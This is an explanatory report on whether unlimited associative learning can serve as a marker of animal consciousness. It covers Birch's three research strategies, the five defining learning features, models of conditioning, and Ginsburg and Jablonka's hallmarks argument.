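# Unlimited associative learning as a marker of consciousness, and whether it depends on a theory

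## How to ask which creatures are conscious

Unlimited associative learning is learning by association so open-ended that no animal could exhaust its possibilities in a lifetime. Simona Ginsburg, of the Open University of Israel, and Eva Jablonka, of Tel Aviv University, propose that any animal capable of it is conscious, and that consciousness had therefore arisen by the time such learning first evolved. Researchers are far from agreeing on what consciousness is. The proposal has drawn attention because it offers a way to decide whether bees, fish and octopuses are conscious without settling that question first, though critics doubt that it can.

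In this report, consciousness means phenomenal consciousness. A creature is conscious in this sense if it has experiences, so that it feels like something to be that creature. Jonathan Birch (2019), in *In Search of the Origins of Consciousness*, illustrates the idea with a dog chasing a ball. Physical processes go on in both as they cross the field, but the chase feels like something only to the dog. A creature that felt one dull ache and nothing else would also be conscious, whether or not it could think about the ache or remember it afterwards.

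### Why verbal report fails for a bee

The usual way to find out whether a person is conscious of something is to ask. In backward masking, a common laboratory procedure, the experimenter flashes an image and replaces it almost at once with another, timed so that the subject reports seeing nothing of the first. The masked image can still affect behaviour. Birch (2020) notes in *The search for invertebrate consciousness* that masked arrowheads push people towards answering on the side to which they point, just as visible arrowheads do. The experimenter therefore relies on subjects' reports to tell who experienced the arrows and who did not, and the method assumes that healthy adults report accurately.

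Bees cannot report what they experience. A researcher can train a bee to fly to a blue card, but the flight shows only that the colour affected the bee's behaviour, and masked arrowheads also affect the behaviour of people who report no experience of them. Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, accept that researchers can independently confirm that a subject consciously experienced a stimulus only in humans, who can report it.

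Brain anatomy is a useful guide to consciousness mainly in other mammals. Their cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, is built much like the human one, and in a 2019 review Birch treats the presence of the same cortical mechanisms as good evidence that they are conscious too. Birds have a structure that may share an origin with the cortex but differs from it substantially, and the differences are greater in reptiles, fish and invertebrates. A bee has about one million neurons, compared with roughly a hundred billion in a human, and its nervous system is organised differently. Bees may still have experiences, but the mechanisms responsible would probably be unlike the human ones, so a search for human mechanisms would miss them.

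The remaining evidence is what animals can do. Birch reports that sceptics in the dispute over insects regularly reply that engineers could build a robot that did the same things, and nobody would think the robot conscious for that reason. So an impressive ability is not enough without some reason to connect it with experience. Ginsburg and Jablonka single out a kind of learning as the ability that matters.

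### Conditioning

Ginsburg and Jablonka's proposal builds on conditioning, a form of learning by association. *The Transition to Experiencing* (2007) describes classical, or Pavlovian, conditioning with the textbook case of a dog, a bell and some food. A dog salivates at the smell of food without having to learn to. Psychologists call the food the unconditioned stimulus and the salivation the unconditioned response. The sound of a bell is neutral at first, meaning that it produces no salivation. If the bell repeatedly rings just before the food arrives, the dog comes to salivate at the bell alone. The bell is now a conditioned stimulus, and the salivation it produces is a conditioned response.

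In reward learning, which psychologists call instrumental or operant conditioning, an animal links its own action to what follows. A hungry rat in a box accidentally presses a lever and a food pellet drops out. After this happens a few times, the rat presses more and more often, because the food reinforces the pressing. Unpleasant consequences can also shape behaviour, as when an animal learns to avoid a place where it received a shock. Ginsburg and Jablonka argue that the two kinds of conditioning are almost always mixed outside the laboratory, since an animal learns about its surroundings and its own actions together.

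Timing matters a good deal to the argument about consciousness. In delay conditioning, the bell is still ringing when the food comes. In trace conditioning, the bell stops and the food arrives after a silence, so the dog can learn the connection only if some trace of the bell persists in its nervous system across the gap. Experiments on people usually replace the bell and food with a tone and a puff of air to the eye. In the trace version, the tone ends perhaps a second before the puff. Someone who has learned the connection blinks before the air arrives.

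Conditioning alone is a poor sign of consciousness. In experiments that Birch cites, rats with severed spinal cords still learned to avoid shocks to their legs, even though the cut kept any information about the shocks from reaching the brain. Only some more demanding kind of learning could count as evidence of experience, and a researcher needs grounds for saying which kind.

### Three strategies

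Birch sorts the ways of investigating which creatures are conscious by how much theory each assumes at the start. In a theory-heavy approach, researchers first develop a complete and well-confirmed theory of human consciousness, then apply it to other animals, such as bees. The philosopher Daniel Dennett recommended this order in the 1990s. Several theories exist, and four recur in the debate.

- **Global workspace theory** describes a brain full of specialised processes, most of them working out of one another's reach, together with a mechanism that broadcasts selected information to many of them at once. A perception becomes conscious when it enters this workspace and so becomes available for memory, planning, decision and speech.
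- **Recurrent processing theory**, which the neuroscientist Victor Lamme developed, starts from the fact that visual signals first sweep forward through the brain's sensory areas and then loop back from later areas to earlier ones. The looping makes the perception conscious, on this view, even if no wider broadcast follows.
- **Higher-order theories** hold that a mental state is conscious only if the subject represents itself as being in that state. An animal that saw a flower but had no representation of its own seeing would therefore have no visual experience.
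- **Integrated information theory** identifies consciousness with the degree to which a system's parts form a causal whole that is more than those parts taken separately. Because very simple systems can have a little of this integration, the theory attributes some consciousness even to a photodiode, a component that does no more than respond to light.

Birch's main example of the theory-heavy approach is the global workspace theory. The evidence for it comes from adults who can report what they see, and in them the workspace broadcasts to many systems, including those for speech, reasoning and thinking about other minds. A bee has no speech, but it may have some internal broadcast. Speech seems unnecessary for consciousness, and perhaps thinking about other minds is too, but the human evidence doesn't show how many systems can be removed before the broadcast is no longer sufficient. If any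 broadcast were sufficient, very simple robots would be conscious, while requiring the full human set would rule out all other animals, and there is no good reason to require it. We could set the cut-off by looking at which animals and brain-damaged patients are conscious, but we would then need to know already what the theory was meant to help us find out.

Less demanding theories have weaker evidence behind them. The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker holds that structures in the midbrain, far older than the cortex, are enough for experience, and Andrew Barron and Colin Klein have argued that insects have structures that do the same job. But the human evidence for Merker's view relies heavily on children born with severe damage to the cortex, who cannot report anything and who often keep some cortical tissue. Birch calls this the dilemma of demandingness. Conditions for consciousness that have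 strong support in humans are too demanding to settle anything about animals, while conditions weak enough to do so lack that support.

Researchers who take a theory-neutral approach list similarities between humans and other animals and argue from them by analogy, trying to leave theories of consciousness for later. Birch's example is the philosopher Michael Tye, who relies on a principle of "same effect, same cause" in *Tense Bees and Shell-Shocked Crabs* (2016). If pain makes people behave in a certain way after an injury, and a crab behaves the same way after a similar injury, then one may infer that pain causes the crab's behaviour too, unless there is a defeater, meaning a reason to think the behaviour has a different cause.

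The principle's usefulness then depends on what counts as a defeater. Without any defeaters, it applies far too widely, because the severed spinal cords of rats and the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 neurons, also avoid things that have harmed them, as people do. Tye thinks the lack of a cortex is not a defeater, and he cites the same children on whom Merker relies. Someone who distrusts that evidence as support for Merker's theory has no reason to trust it here. A list of defeaters also amounts to a view about the minimum that consciousness requires, and Birch argues that such a view is a theory, harder to support than the ones Tye set aside. This argument is strongest against anyone who wants to rule creatures out. A researcher who only gathers favourable evidence, without deciding whether worms are conscious, needs less theory but still has to explain why one similarity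 matters and another does not.

Birch's own approach is theory-light. It assumes one claim about what consciousness does and leaves open what consciousness is. He calls this claim the facilitation hypothesis: phenomenally conscious perception of a stimulus, compared with unconscious perception, facilitates "a cluster of cognitive abilities in relation to that stimulus". The comparison holds everything else fixed, including the stimulus and the difficulty of the task. "Facilitates" is weaker than "makes possible", so the hypothesis is compatible with people being able to do some of these things, more slowly or less reliably, with stimuli they do not consciously perceive. To count as a cluster, the abilities should appear and disappear together within a single experiment, over an individual's development, and from one species to another.

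Birch suggests three candidates for the cluster: trace conditioning, rapid relearning when an experimenter reverses which cue predicts what, and learning that links one sense to another. Using bees as his example, he proposes that researchers first use people's reports to establish which abilities conscious perception helps, then look for those abilities in bees. A sceptic could still say that bees have the abilities without experience, so researchers would next look for a procedure that works on bees as masking works on people. Bees cannot report whether such a procedure has blocked conscious perception. But Birch argues that if one procedure knocked out all three abilities together and left delay conditioning and other simple learning intact, this would be evidence both that it had blocked conscious perception and that the abilities depend on conscious perception. When he wrote, nobody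 had done this with bees, and he took neither side in the dispute about them.

The approach treats the abilities like symptoms of a disease. A cluster of them is evidence of consciousness but doesn't guarantee it, and the evidence is stronger when more of the cluster is present. Birch acknowledges that the approach is not neutral, because it excludes the view that conscious perception makes no difference to cognition at all. Its main difficulty is deciding which abilities belong in the cluster. Birch contends that every currently popular theory is compatible with the facilitation hypothesis, but he also expects their defenders to disagree about which abilities consciousness facilitates. Researchers can't test a bee for the cluster without naming the abilities in it, and naming them may bring back the disagreement between theories.

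### Ginsburg and Jablonka's proposal

Unlimited associative learning is the most developed proposal for a marker of consciousness. Ginsburg and Jablonka began with two companion papers in 2007. In the first, *The Transition to Experiencing*, they discussed the simplest animals with nervous systems and suggested that these animals' sensory states had no function. In the second, they tied the emergence of basic consciousness to the evolution of associative learning in general. By the time of *The Transition to Minimal Consciousness through the Evolution of Associative Learning*, they had narrowed the marker to the unlimited form, and their book *The Evolution of the Sensitive Soul* (2019) set out the full case. Most later critics discuss the version in the 2020 primer they wrote with Birch. In it, Birch and colleagues define unlimited associative learning by five features, including trace conditioning,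 and call it a transition marker, a property whose presence is evidence that a major evolutionary transition is complete. Here the transition is from non-conscious to conscious life. They claim that any animal with unlimited associative learning is conscious, but allow that animals without it may be conscious too.

Readers disagree about which of the three strategies the proposal follows. Birch counts Ginsburg and Jablonka's work among the influences on his theory-light approach. Mikhalevich (2025), in *Consciousness at sea*, classes the marker among theory-neutral approaches and objects that, without a theory to support it, there is little reason to think it reliable. Gottlieb (2024), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the Theory-Light Approach to Non-human Consciousness*, thinks the marker is "tacitly theory-heavy", because only a handful of theories clearly support it.

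Two questions are therefore open. The first is whether unlimited associative learning goes with experience, both in people who can say what they experienced and in animals that cannot. In his 2019 review, Birch called the link "very tentative" because no one had tested it directly. The second is whether someone who does not already accept the global workspace theory, or another particular theory of consciousness, has any reason to trust the marker.

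## What unlimited associative learning is

In their 2020 primer, Birch and colleagues list five features that an animal's learning must have to count as unlimited associative learning. An animal that forms associations but does not show all five has limited associative learning, which Ginsburg and Jablonka do not count as evidence of consciousness.

### The five features and their tests

An animal with unlimited associative learning can learn about compound stimuli, which are patterns of features that the animal could also tell apart, such as a black-and-yellow object that buzzes and has a particular smell. *The Transition to Minimal Consciousness through the Evolution of Associative Learning*, which Ginsburg and Jablonka wrote in 2016 with Zohar Bronfman, sets a strict standard, requiring the animal to learn the features only as a whole. If food follows a blue card with yellow spots, the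 animal should come to respond to that card, but not to plain blue, to yellow spots on another background, or to the same features rearranged. Actions can be compounds too. A rat might get food for pressing a button, turning a dial and then jumping, but not for the same movements in another order. Experimenters test for compound learning with a problem that the animal would get wrong if it judged each feature separately. The nematode *C. elegans* had never passed such a test when the 2016 paper appeared.

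The stimulus must also be novel, meaning that it triggers no reflex and the animal has learned nothing about it before. An experimenter can check this by showing the blue card before training and confirming that the animal does not react. Learning in the sea slug *Aplysia californica* does not meet this condition, because it only strengthens or weakens responses to stimuli that already trigger reflexes.

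Second-order conditioning takes two stages of training. The experimenter first pairs one stimulus, X, with food, and then pairs another, A, with X while giving no food. If the animal now responds to A, then X has acted as the reinforcer, as food did in the first stage. A could in turn give value to a third stimulus, so the animal can build chains of associations. Honey and Dwyer (2021) compare this with sensory preconditioning, which reverses the two stages. The animal first meets A with X, while neither has any value, and then learns that X brings food. Gostolupce, Lay and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Associative Learning Through Higher-Order Conditioning*, call the two designs "deceptively similar". In sensory preconditioning, the animal has to link two neutral stimuli and use the link later. The primer requires only second-order conditioning.

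The list also includes trace conditioning, which is learning to link stimuli separated by a gap in time. The primer doesn't specify how long the gap has to be, though the 2016 paper describes gaps of a minute or more. Tests that use smells are harder to interpret because some of the odour may linger through the gap. Birch and colleagues raise this doubt about the results from bees and flies.

The last feature is the ability to quickly revise the value of a stimulus or an action. The standard test is outcome devaluation. A rat learns to press a lever for a particular food. The experimenter then makes the food unattractive, for example by letting the rat eat its fill elsewhere, and returns the rat to the lever with the food supply turned off. If the rat presses less from the start, it has taken the food's new value into account. If it presses as much as before, it has stored a value for pressing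 itself and will change only after pressing proves unrewarding. *Higher-order unimodal olfactory sensory preconditioning in Drosophila* (2022) draws the same distinction between stored, or "cached", values and knowledge of how events are connected. Cached values allow fast responses but don't reflect a change in the outcome's value.

### From three features to five

In his 2019 review of Ginsburg and Jablonka's book, Birch listed only three features: compound stimuli, novel stimuli and second-order conditioning. The test was then a single experiment on second-order conditioning with novel compound stimuli. Birch required all three together because people seem able to manage some of them separately without awareness. He noted that bees had learned about novel compound images in one experiment and shown second-order conditioning with smells in another, but nobody had looked for the combination.

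The test is harder with five features. *The learning-consciousness connection* (Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka 2021), a reply to critics, describes all five together as learning chains of associations between novel, compound stimuli, across gaps in time, with values that the animal can flexibly revise. An animal could pass the three-feature test of 2019 and fail this one, so the longer list makes it less likely that a creature without experiences would qualify. It also makes the proposal harder to refute. Suppose people learned by second-order conditioning from compound images that they reported not seeing. That would count against the three-feature version, but a defender of the longer list could reply that the images had overlapped in time, or that nobody had checked whether their values were revisable.

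The two additions were not entirely new in 2020. The 2016 paper's definition has three conditions, but the paper also discusses trace conditioning and requires a flexible value system. The status of revisable value is still a little unclear, because the summary at the end of the primer's first part mentions the other four features but not revisable value.

It is also unclear whether an animal has to show all the features at once. Birch and colleagues note in the primer that nobody had directly tested any animal for second-order trace conditioning with compound stimuli. Later they write that an animal qualifies if it succeeds in a variety of tasks that test the different elements. This second standard is much easier to meet, but it is reliable only if the features are parts of a single capacity. Otherwise, an animal might pass each task using a separate, simpler mechanism.

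### How large "unlimited" is

In *Consciousness as we know it*, Jablonka, Ginsburg and Bronfman use "unlimited" to mean that an animal could learn and recall far more associations than it actually forms. No animal can associate everything with everything, and Ginsburg and Jablonka accept that body, senses and way of life restrict what a species can learn.

The number of possible compounds grows quickly with the number of features an animal can detect. With 30 features, each either present or absent, there are 2³⁰ possible compounds, or about 1.07 billion. At one trial a minute for sixteen hours a day, the animal would need some 3,000 years to meet each of them once. Second-order conditioning adds far more possible associations, because the animal can learn that one compound predicts another, and there are more than a billion billion ordered pairs of compounds.

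For Ginsburg and Jablonka's purposes, a compound must be able to have a value that its parts would not predict. The number of compounds alone does not separate unlimited from limited learning, because an animal that learned one value for each feature and added up the values of the features present would also have some response to every one of the billion compounds. *Flexible learning in complex worlds* (2023) calls this feature learning and gives the example of a cleaner fish, which serves other fish as clients and may judge each client by adding up the values of its features. With 30 features, such a learner has only 30 values to learn, and these fix its response to everything it could ever meet. It could never learn that two good signs together mean something bad. The alternative is object learning, in which the animal keeps a separate value for each kind of whole object.

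### Why compounds are hard

The most influential mathematical account of conditioning shows where feature learning breaks down. The Rescorla–Wagner rule gives the change in a stimulus's associative strength, V, on a single trial:

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

V measures how strongly the stimulus predicts the outcome. λ is the strength that the outcome can support, which we can set at 1 when food comes and 0 when it doesn't. ΣV is the sum of V for all the stimuli present, which is the animal's total prediction. The difference in the brackets is the prediction error, or how far the outcome differed from what the animal expected. α and β set the speed of learning; α depends on the stimulus and β on the outcome.

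Suppose αβ is 0.2 and food follows a tone, A. On the first trial the animal expects nothing, so the error is 1 and the tone's strength rises to 0.2. On the second trial the error is 0.8 and the strength rises by 0.16, to 0.36. The steps get smaller as the strength approaches 1. If the experimenter adds a light to the tone once the strength is close to 1, and gives the same food, the animal already expects the food, so the error is close to zero and the animal learns almost nothing about the light. Psychologists have observed this effect in animals and call it blocking.

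Now suppose that food follows the tone alone, A, and the light alone, B, but not the two together, a problem called negative patterning. Training with A and B separately brings each to a strength of 1, so the animal expects 2 from the pair and gets 0. The error of −2 lowers both strengths, but later trials with A or B alone raise them again. If the three kinds of trial are equally common, and learning is equally fast with and without food, the strengths hover around one third. The animal then expects one third from each single stimulus and two thirds from the pair, so it responds most to the pair, which never brings food. More training does not help, because the two strengths cannot each equal 1 and add up to 0.

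Mondragón, Gray and colleagues (2014), in *SSCC TD*, describe the solution that Wagner and Rescorla proposed. The animal has an additional unit, X, which becomes active only when A and B occur together, and which gains and loses strength by the same rule as any other stimulus. On trials with the pair, all three strengths fall. A and B recover on their own trials, but X never appears with food, so it keeps falling until it reaches −2. Every prediction is then right, and learning stops.

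| Stimuli present | Correct prediction | Separate strengths of 1 | With a combination unit of −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 2 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 |

Some compound problems are easier than this one. The 2016 paper illustrates compound learning with the reverse arrangement, in which A and B are each followed by a bad outcome and the pair is followed by a good one. If the bad outcome is the absence of food, the separate strengths of A and B again settle at about one third each, which add up to two thirds for the pair. An animal that responded only when its expectation passed one half would then get every trial right without learning anything about the combination. If A and B each bring a punishment as large as the reward, the strengths settle at zero, and an animal relying on them fails. So whether a success is evidence of compound learning depends on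 the outcomes the experimenter chose.

Even success at negative patterning doesn't prove that the animal has a unit for the combination. *The arguments of associations* (Harris, 2010) solves the task without one by assuming that each stimulus activates several elements, some of which are suppressed when two stimuli occur together. Suppose A and B each activate two elements, and each stimulus silences one of the other's elements when they occur together. If the elements that can be silenced have strengths of 1 and the others have strengths of 0, the animal expects food from A alone and from B alone, but not from both together. Success therefore shows that the animal treats the pair as different from the sum of its parts, but leaves open whether it perceives a single object with both features. This matters because such unified perception is one of the eight capacities that the argument for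 consciousness relies on.

An animal that can detect 30 features would also need about a billion combination units to cover every compound, a thousand times the number of neurons a bee has. It must instead form representations of combinations as it encounters them, or encode them in patterns of activity across many neurons.

### The architecture proposed in 2016

*The Transition to Minimal Consciousness through the Evolution of Associative Learning* proposes three linked mechanisms that would let an animal do this.

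The first builds compounds through a hierarchy of prediction. Early levels of the nervous system register single features, and later levels respond to increasingly specific combinations. The later levels also send predictions back to the earlier ones. When incoming signals differ from a prediction, the difference passes back up and corrects it. An animal also has to predict the effects of its own movements, since turning its head shifts everything it sees. Sea slugs and nematodes do this in a simple way, using a copy of the command to the muscles to suppress the reflex that the movement would otherwise trigger. Bronfman, Ginsburg and Jablonka argue that an animal with long and varied sequences of movement also needs a model of its own body that it keeps up to date.

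A separate memory system stores the compound patterns and can recover a whole pattern from a part of it. The 2016 paper cites evidence that the human hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, does this and sends the completed pattern to the cortex, which uses it to predict the next sensory input.

The animal also needs a value system that can assign value to things evolution never prepared it for. The value depends on the state of the body, so water is a stronger reward for a thirsty animal than for one that has just drunk. In mammals, certain midbrain neurons that release dopamine behave much like the error term in the Rescorla–Wagner rule. Their activity rises when an unexpected reward arrives, stays the same when an expected one arrives, and falls when an expected reward fails to come.

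The 2016 paper shows how the parts would work together when an animal finds a hard, round, black ball and then gets food. A sensory unit combines the ball's features into one pattern, with help from memory and current expectations. When the food arrives, a reinforcement unit registers it and drives a motor response. An association unit compares the reward with the prediction and sends an error signal that strengthens the link between the pattern and the response. The memory unit stores the result. The next time the animal meets the ball, the stored pattern prepares the same response before food appears. The diagrams leave out second-order and trace conditioning, although the paper explains how the ball could itself act as a reward in later learning.

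The case for hierarchical prediction is weaker than the case for the other two parts. Bronfman, Ginsburg and Jablonka infer it partly from the fact that associative learning depends on prediction error, but the Rescorla–Wagner rule computes that error with one subtraction and no hierarchy. In their 2021 reply, Birch and colleagues are more cautious. They describe a simplified version of the architecture that is compatible with predictive theories of the brain but does not depend on them. They keep the association unit at the centre, with two-way connections to the units for sensation, movement, memory and reinforcement. They also accept that a system with only one-way connections could in theory have unlimited associative learning, though they see no reason to think such a system could have evolved.

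The architecture is therefore a hypothesis about how evolution built this kind of learning. Some anatomy fits it. The 2016 paper assigns the memory role to the hippocampus and other areas in vertebrates, to the mushroom bodies and central complex in insects, and to the vertical and superior frontal lobes in octopuses. But the paper defines the units by function and allows one structure to fill several roles, so a match is fairly easy to find.

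### Whether the features belong together

Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka claim that the five features form a natural cluster, meaning that they tend to occur together because they share mechanisms. They start with an animal that recognises compounds in the wild, where it often sees only part of a pattern, such as a predator's tail behind a bush. To react in time, it must associate the part with the whole. If the whole already has a value, learning about the part is a case of second-order conditioning. To tell two patterns apart, the animal must remember one while it examines the other, and trace conditioning also requires memory across a gap. Finally, learned values would be of little use if the animal could not revise them, because a predator can suddenly appear at a feeding place. Birch and colleagues claim only that the features depend on one another in realistic conditions, not that any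 feature logically implies another.

Models of learning give this some support. Temporal-difference learning extends the Rescorla–Wagner rule from whole trials to successive moments, and compares each prediction with the next. A stimulus can then gain strength by leading to a better prediction, even before any food arrives, which produces second-order conditioning. The model also keeps a fading trace of each recent stimulus, which allows learning across a gap. Mondragón and colleagues added combination units and allowed a present stimulus to combine with the trace of one that has ended. One fairly compact procedure can therefore produce learning about compounds, second-order conditioning and trace conditioning. It does not produce revisable value, because it relies on cached values and would fail the devaluation test.

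Experiments on animals also suggest that second-order conditioning and revisable value rely on different kinds of association. *Hierarchical architecture of dopaminergic circuits enables second-order conditioning in Drosophila* (2023) traces second-order conditioning in fruit flies to the mushroom bodies, where one compartment drives learning in others. Those other compartments respond to different kinds of reward, so the fly probably associates the second smell with something good in general rather than with the particular food used in training. The paper links this to the broader finding that second-order conditioning is typically unaffected when the original reward later loses its value. An animal might still revise the values of other stimuli quickly, so the finding doesn't show that the two features occur in different animals. But it creates a difficulty for the strictest version of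 the test, since ordinary second-order conditioning may not produce the freely revisable chains that the 2021 reply describes.

The primer derives three predictions from the cluster claim. One is that as a young animal matures, the appearance of one feature should help others to appear. In *Higher-order trace conditioning in newborn rabbits*, Coureaud, Colombel and colleagues (2022) tested pups on second-order conditioning and sensory preconditioning with gaps between the smells. The pups could associate smells presented 10 and 30 seconds apart, whereas sparse earlier work had suggested that young animals could link two stimuli only if they met them at the same time. So rabbits are capable of both second-order and trace conditioning very early, which fits the prediction. But because newborns already have both abilities, the result cannot show whether one helped the other to develop. To find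 that out, researchers would have to follow several features in the same animals from before they appear. Birch and colleagues have since allowed that some of the underlying capacities, such as feature binding and selective attention, may develop earlier than others and serve other purposes first.

Another prediction, about evolution, is that a species with one of the features should be more likely to have the rest, though the primer allows for exceptions. Fruit flies fit this so far. They are capable of second-order conditioning, and *Fruit flies can learn non-elemental olfactory discriminations* (2020) reports that they can also solve problems in which a mixture of smells means something different from its ingredients. But two features in one species cannot establish a correlation, which requires results from many species on all five features, including species that lack some of them. The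 pond snail *Lymnaea stagnalis* manages second-order conditioning with simple tastes, but when the primer appeared, Birch and colleagues knew of no experiments that had tested such snails on compounds with a match-to-sample task. Until someone runs them, the snail could turn out to be an exception or another case in favour.

The last prediction is that brain damage which impairs one feature should also impair others, while possibly sparing simpler learning. Birch and colleagues cite experiments showing that damage to the hippocampus impairs trace conditioning in humans, rabbits and rats. The 2016 paper cites other work on the role of the hippocampus in learning about compounds. These results support the prediction for two of the five features, but only weakly, because both were known before the primer stated it. The hippocampus might also contain separate mechanisms for the two abilities,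 both of which are destroyed by the same injury. A stronger test would measure all five features in the same animals before and after more precise damage, and check that delay conditioning survived. Even then, the primer predicts only that the other features will not be "completely unaffected", so a small impairment in each would satisfy the prediction.

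## The argument from learning to consciousness

If the five features do belong together and bees have all of them, then bees are good learners, but that alone would not show that they are conscious. Ginsburg and Jablonka connect learning to consciousness with an argument modeled on one from research on the origin of life. Scientists in that field disagree about what life is but have still been able to study how and when it began.

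### Life as the model

The Hungarian chemist Tibor Gánti began by listing eight capacities that most scientists would accept as jointly enough to make something alive, whatever else they believed about life. A system with all eight maintains a boundary, runs a metabolism, stays stable, stores information, regulates its internal conditions, grows, reproduces and eventually dies. Gánti then designed a theoretical model, the chemoton, of the simplest system that could do all this. Jablonka and Ginsburg (2025), in *Consciousness*, describe it as three linked sets of chemical reactions. One set is the metabolism, another forms the membrane, and the last carries information and regulates the system. The eight capacities result from the three sets working together, so the model, unlike the list, explains how the capacities are connected.

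Gánti, and later the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, also proposed that a single property, unlimited heredity, would show that all eight capacities were in place. Unlimited heredity is the capacity to form lineages of any length that vary in open-ended ways. The only known biochemical example is the DNA-based heredity of life on Earth, which could produce far more forms than real lineages could try out even in the age of the universe. Birch and colleagues argue that such heredity could not have arisen without living things. A long molecule that copied itself in an unstructured chemical soup would soon fall apart, so lasting heredity seems to need something like a cell around it. Viruses also have unlimited heredity, but only because they rely on living hosts.

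Some versions of the chemoton have only limited heredity. The philosopher Elizabeth Irvine (2021) explains in *Assessing unlimited associative learning as a transition marker* that these versions represent minimal life, and that the series of models suggests a path from non-living chemistry through minimal life to full life. If evolution followed that path, life existed before unlimited heredity.

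In *On plants and principles*, Linson, Ponkshe and Calvo argue that this starting point overlooks how the variations that arise depend on organisms' interactions with their environment. Birch and colleagues accept this dependence but don't see it as a problem, because "unlimited" describes how many variants are possible, not how many occur.

### A latest possible date

Bronfman, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2016), in *The evolutionary origins of consciousness*, applied Gánti's scheme to consciousness, replacing unlimited heredity with unlimited associative learning. In this scheme, a transition marker is a property that could not have evolved without a set of capacities sufficient for consciousness. If a group of animals had the property at a certain time, consciousness existed by then. It may have existed long before, in animals without the property, so the marker gives only the latest possible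 date for the origin of consciousness.

Human language meets this definition. Hardly anyone doubts that creatures who can describe their experiences have them, but from language we could infer only that consciousness arose no later than modern humans did. A marker that many animals share is more useful because it moves the latest possible date further back. It must still require the whole set of capacities.

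Ginsburg and Jablonka, in *How Did Consciousness Evolve?*, give two reasons for preferring a single marker to a separate search for each capacity. Some of the capacities are hard to identify in an animal, and a list of them does not explain how they interact to form a conscious being. By contrast, psychologists have known for over a century how to test for learning, and a researcher who finds the marker can work backwards to the simplest system that could produce it.

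The marker can never show that an animal lacks consciousness. A snail that fails every test might still feel pain through some simpler mechanism. Even in a conscious species, some individuals may lack this kind of learning. Jablonka and Ginsburg hold that newborn babies feel hunger before they show unlimited associative learning. In their view, the brain organisation that evolved to support the learning is already active, but babies have not yet accumulated the memories that the learning requires. Jablonka and Ginsburg therefore use the marker to date when consciousness evolved in a lineage, not when it first appears in a child. Birch and colleagues have also declined an invitation to add a negative marker, such as the absence of internal maps of the world and the body, because they think more researchers can agree with them if they assert less.

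### The premises

Birch and colleagues list eight hallmarks of consciousness, modelled on the eight capacities of living things that Gánti called hallmarks. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion.

1. Any living organism that has all eight hallmarks is conscious.
2. Unlimited associative learning, as it originally evolved, requires all eight hallmarks.
3. Therefore any animal with unlimited associative learning is conscious.

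Premise 1 claims that the hallmarks are sufficient for consciousness, not that they are necessary. A panpsychist, who believes that all matter has some form of experience, can accept the premise while thinking that consciousness requires much less than the full list. Higher-order theorists, including Brown, LeDoux and Rosenthal in *The Extra Ingredient*, reject the premise because the list does not include representing one's own mental states.

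"Enough" here means enough given the actual laws of nature, which philosophers call nomological sufficiency. For example, heating water to 100 °C at sea level is enough to make it boil, although we can imagine a universe with other laws in which it would not. Some philosophers argue that zombies, creatures physically identical to people but without any experiences, are possible under other laws. Premise 1 is compatible with that view, since it concerns only creatures that live under the laws we have.

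Birch and colleagues also restrict the premise to living organisms, so it does not cover a machine with all eight hallmarks. The restriction makes no difference for bees or fish, which are alive, but it leaves open whether being alive contributes to consciousness. If it does, premise 1 contains a ninth condition that every animal meets and nobody has specified.

In their 2025 paper, Jablonka and Ginsburg make the stronger claim that the processes behind the hallmarks constitute basic experience, just as linked chemical reactions constitute life. The argument works without this claim, because the hallmarks could be reliable evidence of experience without constituting it. The comparison with life is also weakest on this point. Once a chemist has explained how a system feeds, grows and copies itself, little remains to ask about whether it is alive, whereas someone could know that a bee had all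 eight hallmarks and still wonder whether it felt anything. Jablonka and Ginsburg concede that "there is some gap" between phenomenal consciousness and any account of behaviour, cognition and neural activity, but they regard their own account as the closest that biology can come.

As Birch and colleagues point out, a longer and more demanding list of hallmarks makes it more plausible that the hallmarks suffice for consciousness. But it also makes premise 2 less plausible, because the learning has to require every hallmark on the list, and a single mistaken requirement makes the premise false. If each of the eight requirements had a 95 per cent chance of being correct, and they were independent, the chance that all eight were correct would be about 66 per cent. The hallmarks overlap, so the real figure would probably be higher.

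| Hallmark | What it means |
|---|---|
| Binding and differentiation | Perceiving a blue box as one object, while still being able to tell its colour from its shape |
| Integration over time | Holding on to information long enough to combine it with what comes next |
| Evaluative system | Treating stimuli and actions as good or bad |
| Selective attention and exclusion | Making some stimuli more prominent and suppressing others |
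| Global accessibility and broadcast | Combining information from perception, memory and evaluation, and sending the result back to these and other systems |
| Intentionality | Representing the world and one's own body |
| Agency and embodiment | Having a body and selecting what to do with it |
| Self–other registration | Distinguishing the effects of one's own actions from events in the outside world |

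### Why the learning should need each hallmark

The case for binding is strong because unlimited associative learning by definition includes learning about compounds. An animal that passes a test of compound learning must combine the features somehow, although on Harris's account of negative patterning it need not perceive them as a single object.

Trace conditioning gives an equally good reason to infer some integration over time, since something in the animal must persist after the first stimulus ends. But Birch and colleagues also associate this hallmark with working memory and, in conscious animals, with the sense that the present moment lasts for a short while. The fading trace in temporal-difference models need not involve either.

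An animal can learn from rewards only if it can register that food is good, so both limited and unlimited associative learning require an evaluative system. The unlimited form also requires values that are easy to revise, so the 2025 list describes the hallmark as the ability to treat the same thing as good in one situation, bad in another and neutral in a third. Unlimited associative learning requires that ability by definition.

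Attention is a less certain case. Birch and colleagues say that an animal needs it to pick out a compound stimulus from the background, and Ginsburg and Jablonka give the example of an animal that ignores green or bad-smelling apples and takes only the fragrant red ones. An animal meets too many features at once to learn about all of them, so it must select some. But the Rescorla–Wagner rule already provides some selection, because it produces blocking by subtraction alone. In their 2021 reply, Birch and colleagues see no need for separate attention networks, and suggest that perception, memory and evaluation each amplify some signals and suppress others. Few animals with a complex nervous system would lack selective attention in this broad sense.

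The primer's reason for global accessibility is that an animal must integrate information from several senses. But its own definition allows all the features of a compound to come from one sense, so an animal that learned only about visual patterns could satisfy it. *How Did Consciousness Evolve?* gives a better reason. A red apple has a smell, resembles apples that the animal remembers and leads it to expect a reward, so sensory, memory and evaluative systems all have to contribute even when the animal can only see the apple. Outcome devaluation supports this, because a rat that passes the test must use information about the food's new value when it decides whether to press.

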